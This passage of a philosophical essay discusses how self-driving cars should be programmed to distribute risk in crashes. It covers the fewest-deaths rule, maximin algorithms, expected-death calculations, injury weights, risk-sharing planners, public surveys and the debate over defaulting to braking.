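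Whether Eva has a complaint also depends on what she compares the rule with. To take invented figures, suppose that her yearly risk of death is 30 in a million from human drivers, 10 in a million from self-driving cars that toss a coin, and 10.2 in a million from self-driving cars that follow the fewest-deaths rule. Either kind of self-driving car makes her much safer, so allowing the cars passes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test. Choosing the fewest-deaths rule over the coin fails it, because that choice raises her risk by 0.2 in a million to lower other people's. A manufacturer can't justify the choice by pointing out how much safer the cars have made her, because she would be slightly safer still if they tossed a coin.

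The manufacturer could compensate for the difference by having its cars leave cyclists more room when overtaking. Eva could reply that she wants both the extra room and the coin. But every other road user could ask for the best version of everything too, and no set of programs can satisfy them all. It seems reasonable to judge the driving rules as a package, provided that the extra room is part of the package and not something cyclists should have had anyway.

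*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016) discusses programs that minimise the number and severity of injuries. It treats the danger of raising certain groups' risks as a central issue, and also considers bad incentives and fairness. *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (Berkey 2020) argues that manufacturers should distribute risk fairly among groups of road users, which requires considering more than the total number of deaths.

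### What people would have agreed to

Thomson made a similar argument about six railway workmen who draw lots each morning for their places on the track, so that each has a one in six chance of working alone. Before the draw, all six would want a bystander to turn a runaway trolley away from the five and towards the one. Thomson suggested that this could help to explain why the bystander may turn it.

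Christie objects that hypothetical consent is not consent. A man who would have bet on a horse if offered the bet owes nothing when the horse loses. The workers in Thomson's picnicker example at least knew about the danger and took extra pay for it, but Ana may never have heard of the program, used a self-driving car or had any choice about sharing the road with one.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's version does better here because it relies on people's interests rather than their agreement. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who hasn't consented if the operation is the patient's best chance, but this is partly because the patient can't answer. Road users can answer, and a government could ask them before it approved the program. If Ana has a right not to be killed, she didn't give it up just because doing so would have been in her interest.

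The argument also risks justifying too much. In 1975 Harris imagined a society that had perfected organ transplants. Whenever two or more patients needed different organs, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill that person and distribute the organs. This "survival lottery" would lower everyone's chance of dying early, so everyone would have the same self-interested reason to accept it as the six have to accept the left turn, yet most people find the lottery abhorrent.

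Defenders of the fewest-deaths rule can say that a car with failed brakes will run somebody over however it is programmed, whereas doctors who refuse to take part in Harris's lottery kill nobody. This is a good reply, but it depends on Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them. Someone who thinks that going straight merely lets the five die can put the left turn in the same category as the lottery. Equal risks can help decide between two ways of killing when killing is unavoidable, but they don't show that killing is unavoidable in the Ana case.

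Self-interest also does not explain why people on the pavement should have special protection. A person who is equally likely to be in a café or in the road and wants only to survive will want the car to count café customers and pedestrians equally. The German commission's rule about non-involved people therefore needs some other basis.

People may also care about more than survival. Someone might object on religious grounds to being saved by a machine that killed another person to do it. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, begin from the fact that citizens of liberal democracies hold reasonable but incompatible moral and religious doctrines. Even if people who set aside all such convictions would unanimously choose a rule, citizens who hold them may still lack reason to accept it.

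### When the victim comes into view

By the time the brakes fail, the six people are standing in particular places. Ana's chance of dying if the car turns left has risen from 1/6 to 1, so she has a strong reason to object. But her objection is not enough by itself to cancel the policy, because if cars followed the rule only until they detected the person they were about to hit, and then went straight, everyone's chance of dying, as judged before anyone's position was known, would go back up to 5/6.

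A case from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk challenges people who want to distinguish between choosing before the victims are known and choosing afterwards. As *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells it, a train will kill two people unless someone pushes a third off a footbridge into its path. All three are in closed suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. If each is equally likely to be in each place, pushing the suitcase raises everyone's chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3.

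Someone who normally opposes pushing people off bridges might allow it here, since it is in everybody's expected interest. But suppose the push takes some time and the suitcases open halfway through. This person would then have to stop, although the only change is that they now know who is inside. The same essay considers whether they could avoid stopping partway by refusing to start, because they foresee that they will stop, or by committing at the start to finishing. It argues that neither works in every case.

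A crash program makes commitment easy, because the car will follow it whoever is in the road. But a strict opponent of the fewest-deaths rule can reply more simply that pushing the suitcase would be wrong even while it was closed, because the victim's right never depended on anyone knowing who they were. This position is consistent, but it has the serious drawback of forbidding a push that all three people would want for their own sake.

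The ruling on hijacked aircraft suggests that German judges might reject a rule even if it lowered each person's overall risk of death. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. The six people who challenged it flew often, but they presumably also spent much of their lives in places that such a plane might hit. The judges considered the passengers' dignity rather than whether the power to shoot down aircraft made these six safer overall.

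The Ethics Commission can't distinguish crash programs from the Act merely by saying that nobody knows the victims when the rule is written. A better distinction is that the Act left a minister to make the final decision about a particular aircraft, whereas a program leaves nobody free to choose between particular people. Removing that choice reduces the danger of favouritism or panic, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that a fixed order to kill an innocent person violates that person's dignity as much as a minister's order would.

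### Raising the lowest chance of survival

The six people in the Ana case were trying to maximise their average chance of survival. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of a society would be more cautious. He argued that behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will be, they would make the worst position as good as possible. Derek Leben turned this rule, called maximin, into a crash algorithm in 2017.

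Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains it with a car that has one passenger and four pedestrians ahead. If the car brakes in its lane, the passenger has a 99% chance of surviving and each pedestrian has 5%. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has 1% and each pedestrian has 99%. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each manoeuvre, which is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving.
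2. Choose the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest, which is braking.
3. If two manoeuvres tie, set aside the tied values and compare the next lowest. If they remain tied to the end, choose at random.

The car therefore brakes and hits the four pedestrians. Braking would kill 3.81 people on average, while swerving would kill 1.03. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 23.8% chance of surviving if the car brakes and 79.4% if it swerves. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the algorithm would swerve instead, even though the average deaths would hardly change.

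When deaths are certain, the result depends on how the program sets aside tied values. In the Ana case, the lowest chance of survival is 0 whether the car goes straight or turns left. If the program removes one 0 from each list, going straight still leaves four zeros while turning left leaves only ones, so the car turns left. Keeling reads the algorithm this way, as the rule economists call leximin, and notes that it saves the greater number when outcomes are certain. If the program instead removes every 0 at once, only ones remain in both lists, and the car would choose at random. Even on Keeling's reading, a tiny uncertainty can reverse the choice. If each of the five had a 1% chance of surviving a collision and Ana had none, the car would hit the five.

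Leben's algorithm can also reward carelessness, since it protects whoever is most likely to die. A cyclist without a helmet may fare better than one with a helmet. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that such dilemmas are rare, so helmets are still worth wearing for protection in all other accidents. That is a fair answer to the worry about incentives, but it doesn't show that the cyclist with the helmet should be the one to die.

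Theorists have long disputed whether people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average well-being. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, likewise holds that such people would maximise their expected well-being.

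Rawlsians usually reply that the choosers shouldn't have these probabilities. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that people choosing fundamental principles of justice should reason under moral ideals stronger than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out giving them equal probabilities. But Weithman allows that a theory that does so may be appropriate for some narrower questions of distribution. How to program a car for crashes looks like one of these questions, and Leben's algorithm already relies on estimates of each person's chance of survival. It is hard to see why the choosers should know those chances but not their chance of being the passenger.

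Keeling's main objection, from 2018, relies on the Archimedean property, an assumption of standard decision theory. Under this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should accept some chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B. Let A be staying unhurt, B a broken leg and C death. Nearly everyone would accept a one in a billion risk of death to avoid a certain broken leg, but someone who always avoids the worst possible outcome would choose the broken leg.

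Suppose a self-driving car is about to crash, with 20 people at risk, and has two possible manoeuvres. The first gives one person a 1% chance of surviving and the other 19 a 99% chance. The second gives all 20 a 2% chance. Leben's algorithm chooses the second, which will probably kill nearly everyone, because it raises the lowest chance from 1% to 2%. Rawlsians can reject the Archimedean property, but they would still have to defend this choice. Keeling also doubts that a chance of survival is itself a primary good, Rawls's term for things that people need whatever else they want. If only survival matters, the person with the lowest chance isn't clearly the worst off.

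Leben has replied that the algorithm's results seem less strange to people who take the veil seriously, and that any moral rule will sometimes have counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. Both points also apply to the fewest-deaths rule, so they don't favour maximin. Leben continues to defend maximin in *Ethics for Robots*.

A further problem doesn't depend on rejecting Rawls. *Towards Just AI Systems* points out that applying Rawls's principle to each system separately doesn't guarantee that the whole society will satisfy it. Similarly, applying it to each crash doesn't guarantee that the overall policy will satisfy it. If the five people in Leben's example are equally likely to be the passenger, his algorithm gives each a 23.8% chance of surviving, while minimising deaths gives each a 79.4% chance. Minimising deaths therefore gives even the worst-off person a better prospect.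 Someone who wanted to raise the minimum would do better to compare whole policies than to apply maximin in each crash.

Maximin applied to policies would still protect Eva. The fewest-deaths rule gives her no chance of surviving a collision with her five colleagues' taxi, whereas a coin toss gives everyone an even chance, so a cautious chooser who might turn out to be Eva would pick the coin toss. That chooser would accept the fewest-deaths rule when people share the dangerous places fairly evenly, but not when the same people are always in them.

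### Approving of a rule and living with it

Surveys suggest that many people don't want the fewest-deaths rule for their own cars, though we might expect them to if it is in everybody's interest. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans online in six studies, published in 2016. In one study of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when asked about buying a car, people preferred one that would protect them. In another study, participants rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100. The median was 59 if the government left the cars unregulated and 21 if it required them to minimise deaths. The researchers warned that such a law might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

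Nyholm doubts that these attitudes are a good basis for ethical arguments. Few of the participants had experience of self-driving cars, and the surveys didn't ask them to justify their answers. The answers also seem inconsistent, because nobody could seriously propose that everyone else's car should minimise harm while their own protects them. The Mercedes representative's statement about occupants caused an outcry in 2016, but Nyholm suggests that the people who complained may not have thought of themselves as future Mercedes owners.

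The answers about buying cars aren't necessarily inconsistent, however. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the choice of settings is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever other people do, a car that protects its own passengers is safer for them. But if all cars do this, everyone is less safe than if all cars minimise harm. They conclude that self-interested people should want one compulsory setting. On this account, it makes sense to praise the fewest-deaths rule, hope that other people's cars follow it, and buy one that puts its passengers first if the law allows it.

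The resistance to regulation is harder to explain this way, because a law would bind everybody. This resistance may be partly because the surveys asked about buying a car. Someone who kept an old car could benefit from other people's altruistic cars without riding in one. Participants were also thinking of themselves as passengers, and in the example of one passenger and ten pedestrians, the passenger is always in the minority. They were in Eva's position, so their reluctance doesn't show how people would choose if they were equally likely to be any of the eleven.

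Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) came closer to testing that in a later series of experiments. They asked some participants to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma, and then to judge an ordinary version of it. These participants were more willing than others to favour the greater good, including when they considered a policy for self-driving cars. The exercise seems to make the fewest-deaths rule more acceptable by asking people to assume that their chances are equal. A cyclist who always rides alone does not have equal chances, so she could accept the reasoning and still reject the rule.

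## What the rule has to compare when deaths are uncertain and injuries count

In the Ana case, anyone the car hits will die. In a real crash, a pedestrian may jump clear, or the car may lose most of its speed before hitting them. The software can't know beforehand how many people will die, so it has to work with estimated chances of death.

### Fractions of a death

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple formula for scoring a path. The program lists the possible outcomes $x$ of taking path $X$, multiplies the severity of each, $s(x)$, by its probability, and adds up the results:

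$$f(X) = \sum_{x} s(x)\,P(x \mid X).$$

In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past works only if the bus driver swings back in time. If the driver doesn't, the crash is worse than a head-on collision. Goodall thinks the hardest technical problem is estimating the probabilities and the hardest moral problem is choosing the severities.

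If severity is simply the number of people who die, the score is the number of expected deaths. Let $p_i(m)$ be the probability that person $i$ dies under manoeuvre $m$. The car then takes the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

$$E(m) = \sum_i p_i(m).$$

Suppose the car must hit either two people, who would each have a 30% chance of dying, or one person, who would have a 50% chance. Expected deaths are 0.6 for the pair and 0.5 for the single person, so the car hits the single person. In 1,000 crashes like this, about 500 people would die instead of 600.

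In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) applies the same calculation to a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus that is partly in its lane. A collision would put 30 people at risk, while driving over the cliff would certainly kill the car's one occupant. If each of the 30 has a one in three chance of dying, a collision means ten expected deaths, so the car drives over the cliff. It would do the same whenever their average chance of dying was above one in 30.

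A rule that minimises expected deaths can choose the option with the higher chance that somebody dies. Suppose the two people in the first example are standing so close together that they will either both die or both survive. Hitting them then carries a 30% chance of any death, against 50% for hitting the single person. The car still hits the single person, because that gives 0.5 expected deaths, while hitting the pair gives 0.6.

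The rule also doesn't protect whoever is in most danger. The single person faces a 50% risk and neither member of the pair faces more than 30%, so Leben's maximin algorithm would steer the car into the pair. The single person has more at stake than either of the others, and so has a stronger complaint than Ana, who could say only that she had as much to lose as each of the five.

Fractions also make it harder to defend the rule as a tally of equal claims. If everyone has a claim not to be killed by the car, it isn't obvious that a 30% risk of death counts as three-tenths of a claim. The best defence is to consider the whole fleet, where the fractions add up to whole deaths, such as 500 rather than 600. But a numbers sceptic will reject this too, because it adds up deaths across many crashes.

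Probabilities can even reverse what the rule requires in the Ana case. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, reproduce figures from a British study of 108 collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. At 30 to 40 kilometres per hour, 4% of the injuries were fatal, and above 60, half were. Suppose the car's brakes still work a little and the five are standing farther away than Ana, so that the car would hit Ana at over 60 kilometres per hour or the five at about 35. Hitting Ana would then cause 0.5 expected deaths and hitting the five would cause 0.2, so the rule requires the car to spare Ana and drive into the five.

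### The rider with the helmet

The sum gives everybody's death the same weight, but it can direct the car towards people who are better protected. Suppose the car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The one with a helmet would die with probability 0.2 and the one without with probability 0.6, so the car hits the rider with the helmet. Goodall and Lin both use this example, and both note that the same reasoning steers the car towards vehicles with good safety ratings. Lin writes that the program begins to resemble "a targeting algorithm", and the people it targets have done nothing wrong. They just cared about safety or needed a large car for a large family.

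People's bodies, as well as their equipment, affect their chance of surviving a crash. Goodall quotes an analysis of American road deaths in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar crash, a woman 28% more likely than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A program that used these figures to minimise deaths would hit the young rather than the old and the sober rather than the drunk.

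Minimising expected deaths can mean hitting the younger of two drivers, whereas most people who want cars to take account of age want them to spare the young. Suppose that a 20-year-old driver has 60 years left to live and a 10% chance of dying if hit, while a 70-year-old has 15 years left and a 30% chance. Hitting the younger driver would cause 0.1 expected deaths and the loss of six expected years of life, compared with 0.3 deaths and four and a half years for the older one. A manufacturer that minimised expected deaths could claim to obey the German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics, because age affects only its predictions, but its car would still hit the 20-year-old.

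Imperfect sensors create another unintended inequality. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that children are harder to detect because they are small. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to one shape being an adult and a 60% probability to another being a child, and that either would have a 50% chance of dying if hit. The expected deaths are then 0.475 for hitting the adult and 0.3 for hitting the child, so the child counts for less because the sensors detect the child less reliably.

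Like Leben's algorithm, the rule punishes people for taking precautions, and Lin adds that it may encourage some riders to ride without helmets. If enough of them did, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. The table shows how strong the incentive is by giving a rider's chance of dying when the car must hit either that rider or another one. If both are equally protected, the car picks at random.

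| | The other rider has a helmet | The other rider is bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| Rider with a helmet | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bareheaded rider | 0 | 0.3 |

Taking off the helmet helps only in dilemmas where the other rider is wearing one, and then it lowers the risk by 0.1. In any other serious crash it raises the risk by 0.4. A rider who understood this would ride without a helmet only if such dilemmas were more than four times as common as all other serious crashes.

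However, riders may react to headlines instead of probabilities, and a few of them could cancel the benefit. Hitting the rider with the helmet, instead of tossing a coin between the two riders, saves 0.2 expected deaths. A rider who stops wearing a helmet because of such a headline, and then has an ordinary serious crash, adds 0.4 expected deaths, which cancels the gain from two dilemmas.

A defender of the rule can accept this and apply the rule to whole policies. If programming cars to ignore helmets leads to fewer deaths overall, because more people keep wearing helmets, someone who wants the fewest deaths should program them that way. The program could still use broad categories, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car occupant, which help a lot in predicting who will survive.

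Ignoring helmets would also be fairer to the rider who wears one, though it would add 0.2 expected deaths in each such dilemma. Lin also considers the view that the car should target the bareheaded rider for being reckless. That would add 0.4 expected deaths compared with hitting the other rider, and would make the choice depend on judging people's conduct.

### How many injuries equal a death

A rule that minimises expected deaths ignores non-fatal injuries. Suppose that one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian, while another will certainly cripple three people but kill nobody. The rule favours the second manoeuvre. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to say how much injuries count relative to deaths. If a death is as bad as $k$ crippling injuries, the expected harm is equivalent to $0.1k$ crippling injuries for the first manoeuvre and 3 for the second, so the first is better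 only if $k$ is below 30.

A rule that counts crippling injuries as well as deaths needs a common unit, which the fewest-deaths rule seemed to avoid, because someone has to decide how many injuries equal one death. Goodall considers using money, since insurers already price both, but a car that minimised insurance costs would also hit the cheaper of two vehicles.

A rule can avoid setting a rate of exchange between deaths and injuries by putting deaths first and using injuries only to break ties. This works when deaths are certain, but probabilities of death are almost never exactly equal, so a one-in-a-million difference in the risk of death would outweigh any number of crippling injuries.

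Pickering and Burnham chose a scale instead. Their simulated car can steer into pedestrians or stay on course and hit a rigid barrier, which would injure the people inside. It predicts how fast it would hit the pedestrians and how deeply its front would crumple against the barrier, and converts both into five levels of severity with these weights:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
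| Weight | 1 | 4 | 36 | 576 | 14,400 |

The weights are the squares of 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120. The researchers made them rise steeply so that the car would avoid the worst injuries. One person at level 5 counts as much as 25 people at level 4. We can learn from crash data how often an injury happens, but not how many such injuries would be as bad as a more severe one, so no crash data could confirm that 25 is the right number.

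In one of the paper's examples, a car with two occupants brakes from 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) but will still hit either two pedestrians or a barrier at about 17 metres per second. The paper gives the pedestrians a combined score of 476 and the occupants 390, so the car hits the barrier. But the occupants' score seems to be a mistake. The paper puts the crumpling about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4, which makes each occupant's score $0.29 \times 36 + 0.71 \times 576$, or about 417, and their total about 834. Swapping the two percentages produces the published figure. With the corrected score, the car would hit the pedestrians.

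Other engineers have tried not to rank injuries at all. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, explicitly decline to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. They measure harm from 0 to 1 by the probability of a serious injury or worse, estimated from American crash records. But this in effect ranks death and serious injury as equal, because two crashes that are equally likely to cause at least a serious injury get the same score, even if one is far more likely to kill.

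### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues published their planner as open-source software. It was among the first to turn ethical principles into a program that can steer a car through ordinary traffic as well as emergencies. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to every road user on each one, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do.
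2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" is allowed only if nothing better is available, so the car may have to stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost. Normally this includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It takes the cheapest path and starts again.

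The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and place of impact, and whether a person has a vehicle around them. It leaves out age and sex. The cost of risk combines four terms:

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so it rises when the danger falls on a few people.
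- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the programmer chooses.
- $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility. It makes the car less concerned about people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, though never wholly indifferent to them.

The discount could do more than the researchers intend. As printed, $J_R$ is a sum, while $J_B$ is an average, so on a busy road the car could lower the value it minimises by putting a rule-breaker in more danger. Averaging both terms would prevent this. The researchers also admit that software can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

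The other terms can make the car choose differently than it would under the fewest-deaths rule. The table applies them to the earlier example, assuming that the car is empty, everyone's weights are equal, nobody is responsible, harm means the chance of death, and the power in $J_M$ is 1.

| | Hit the pair (30% each) | Hit the single person (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.20 | 0.17 |
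| Inequality, $J_E$ | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Worst harm, $J_M$ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total cost | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Hitting the single person gives a lower average risk and fewer expected deaths, but the inequality and worst-harm terms outweigh the average risk, so the car hits the pair. In the original Ana case, the inequality and the worst harm are the same in both directions. Only the average risk differs, so the car turns left and kills Ana. Programs that make the same choice when death is certain can therefore make different choices when it is only probable.

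Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others were clearly lower with the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The results for harm in crashes that occurred in the simulation were less conclusive. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm with both planners, but there were few crashes.

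The tests show that other people are safer when the software considers them, but not whether fairness leads to more deaths, because the tests didn't include a planner that minimised only the total risk. The researchers also leave the choice of weights to society, so a manufacturer that installed the software would still have to decide how much inequality to accept for one fewer expected injury.

Later planners also multiply probability by harm but use the result differently. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a program by trial and error on recorded traffic. It earns rewards for driving well while keeping its total risk to road users below a fixed limit. Dangerous moments are rare in such recordings, so the training repeats them more often. The program reduced risk more than the alternatives did, but it predicted where pedestrians and cyclists would go by using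 the paths they really took, with some random error added, and a real car wouldn't have that information.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may have calculated that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know this and may react badly. Their own planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others, and can minimise the risk to the car, to everyone else or to both.

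In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the car's risk and other road users' risk together raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with minimising only its own, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it exposed the car to so much risk. The researchers had to set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers didn't respond to what the car did, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads.

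### Accepting risk for other people

Riding in a car with such a planner means accepting slightly more danger so that others face less. Earlier surveys about certain death suggest that people would refuse, since respondents wanted cars that protected their own passengers. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, instead asked a sample of Germans about small risks.

Each participant saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one of them made it more likely to hit that one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. A crash was least likely in the middle position. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered two questions about the set-up correctly. The study counted only their answers, which made the sample less representative than the original group.

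On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it farther when the numbers were more unequal. They accepted a higher chance of a crash in exchange for fewer deaths if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined themselves as the car's passenger, even though a crash would then kill them too. They also gave cyclists slightly more room than drivers.

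The shifts were small, at about two of the 99 steps for each increase in the imbalance, and nobody was really at risk. Still, Krügel and Uhl's survey adds evidence to the dispute over whether people want the number of lives to count. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reported in a 2025 book that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks the figures are reversed and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. Krügel and Uhl's respondents could stay neutral by leaving the car in the middle, but on average they moved it in favour of the larger group.

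### Whether such choices arise

Many engineers think such dilemmas hardly ever happen. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), a driver would have to notice an imminent collision in time to consider alternatives, have only one alternative path, which also leads to a fatal collision, and still be able to steer into it. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, said that in millions of miles they had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016).

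David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports his view that the dilemma is a myth, because a self-driving car should in theory never end up unable to prevent an accident. The magazine asks whether that is true.

As a claim about collisions, it is too strong. Goodall describes a car waiting at a red light, surrounded by other cars, as a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The car can't get out of the way, however good its software is. Waymo's taxis still crash too. San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*, reports an American insurance institute's finding that they had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, which leaves about a third. In Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025), Waymo's co-chief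 executive Tekedra Mawakana says that the company talks about "when" its cars will be involved in fatal crashes, not "whether".

Most of those crashes will not involve a choice between victims, so the engineers may be right that dilemmas are rare. But even if Waymo's cars had met no such choice in 270 million miles, that would rule out only rates above about one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so the record would still be compatible with about 33,000 dilemmas a year if every car drove itself. The true number is probably much lower, but nobody can infer that from the mileage so far.

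Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem doesn't fit the way self-driving cars work. Unlike a bystander at a switch, who makes one choice and knows what will follow, a self-driving car makes a long series of choices, always with incomplete information about its surroundings, and selects whichever action has the highest expected total reward over time. To teach it what to do in the Ana case, engineers would have to simulate many such cases and tell it which result was right, and Roff says the mathematics can't give them that answer if they don't already know it.

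That is a good reason not to expect the software to answer the question, but the question remains, and Roff recommends examining the goals and values that engineers give these systems. If a car in training loses 100 points for every collision with people, it will learn that hitting five people at once is no worse than hitting one. If it instead loses 100 points for every person it hits, it will learn that hitting more people is worse. Engineers have to choose between these penalties even if they never think about Ana.

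A self-driving car distributes risk even when nothing goes wrong. Whenever it overtakes a cyclist with a bus coming the other way, its position in the lane makes one collision slightly more likely and the other slightly less. Krügel and Uhl conclude that dilemmas of this kind are a normal part of traffic and that braking does not remove them. Stanford HAI's *designing ethical self driving cars* reports that manufacturers tend to say they program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems, but a car programmed to be safe still has to choose its position in the lane.

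### Braking as the default

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, wants cars to brake by default in a crash. Swerving adds dangers the car may be unable to estimate. Other drivers may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may skid, roll over or hit somebody its sensors missed. Even the number of people in front of the car may be uncertain. Until cars can manage such uncertainty, he argues, braking in the lane is the best way to reduce risk.

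He finds support in United Nations Regulation No. 157, which permits an evasive manoeuvre only if three conditions hold:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake so hard that the driver can't cope.

If these conditions applied to the Ana case, the car could not turn left, because doing so would hit her. It would stay in its lane and kill the five. A program with this rule never steers at one person to spare others, and it doesn't need a scale of injuries to choose between victims.

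The rule still requires comparison, because to apply the first condition, the car has to estimate the risks of braking and swerving for several people and decide which is safer overall. Braking isn't always safer. Lin mentions wet roads and vehicles following too closely, and Goodall notes that braking and swerving together often works better at motorway speeds.

The case for braking by default also depends on numbers. Suppose that braking in the lane would leave five people with a 10% chance of dying each, while swerving would give one person a 20% chance. Expected deaths are 0.5 for braking and 0.2 for swerving. If dangers that the car can't detect add more than 0.3 expected deaths to the swerve, braking is safer and Hölzer is right. If they add only 0.05, always braking would cause about 250 more deaths than swerving in 1,000 such crashes. Crash research has to determine which figure is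 closer to the truth, and the answer may change as sensors improve.

A manufacturer that programs a car to brake because swerving is too uncertain has compared the expected harm of both, and should be ready to revise the program when the estimates improve. If it instead chooses braking because nobody may steer a car at Ana, it hasn't compared expected harms, and it would have to keep the car in its lane even if the sensors were perfect and the five were certain to die.
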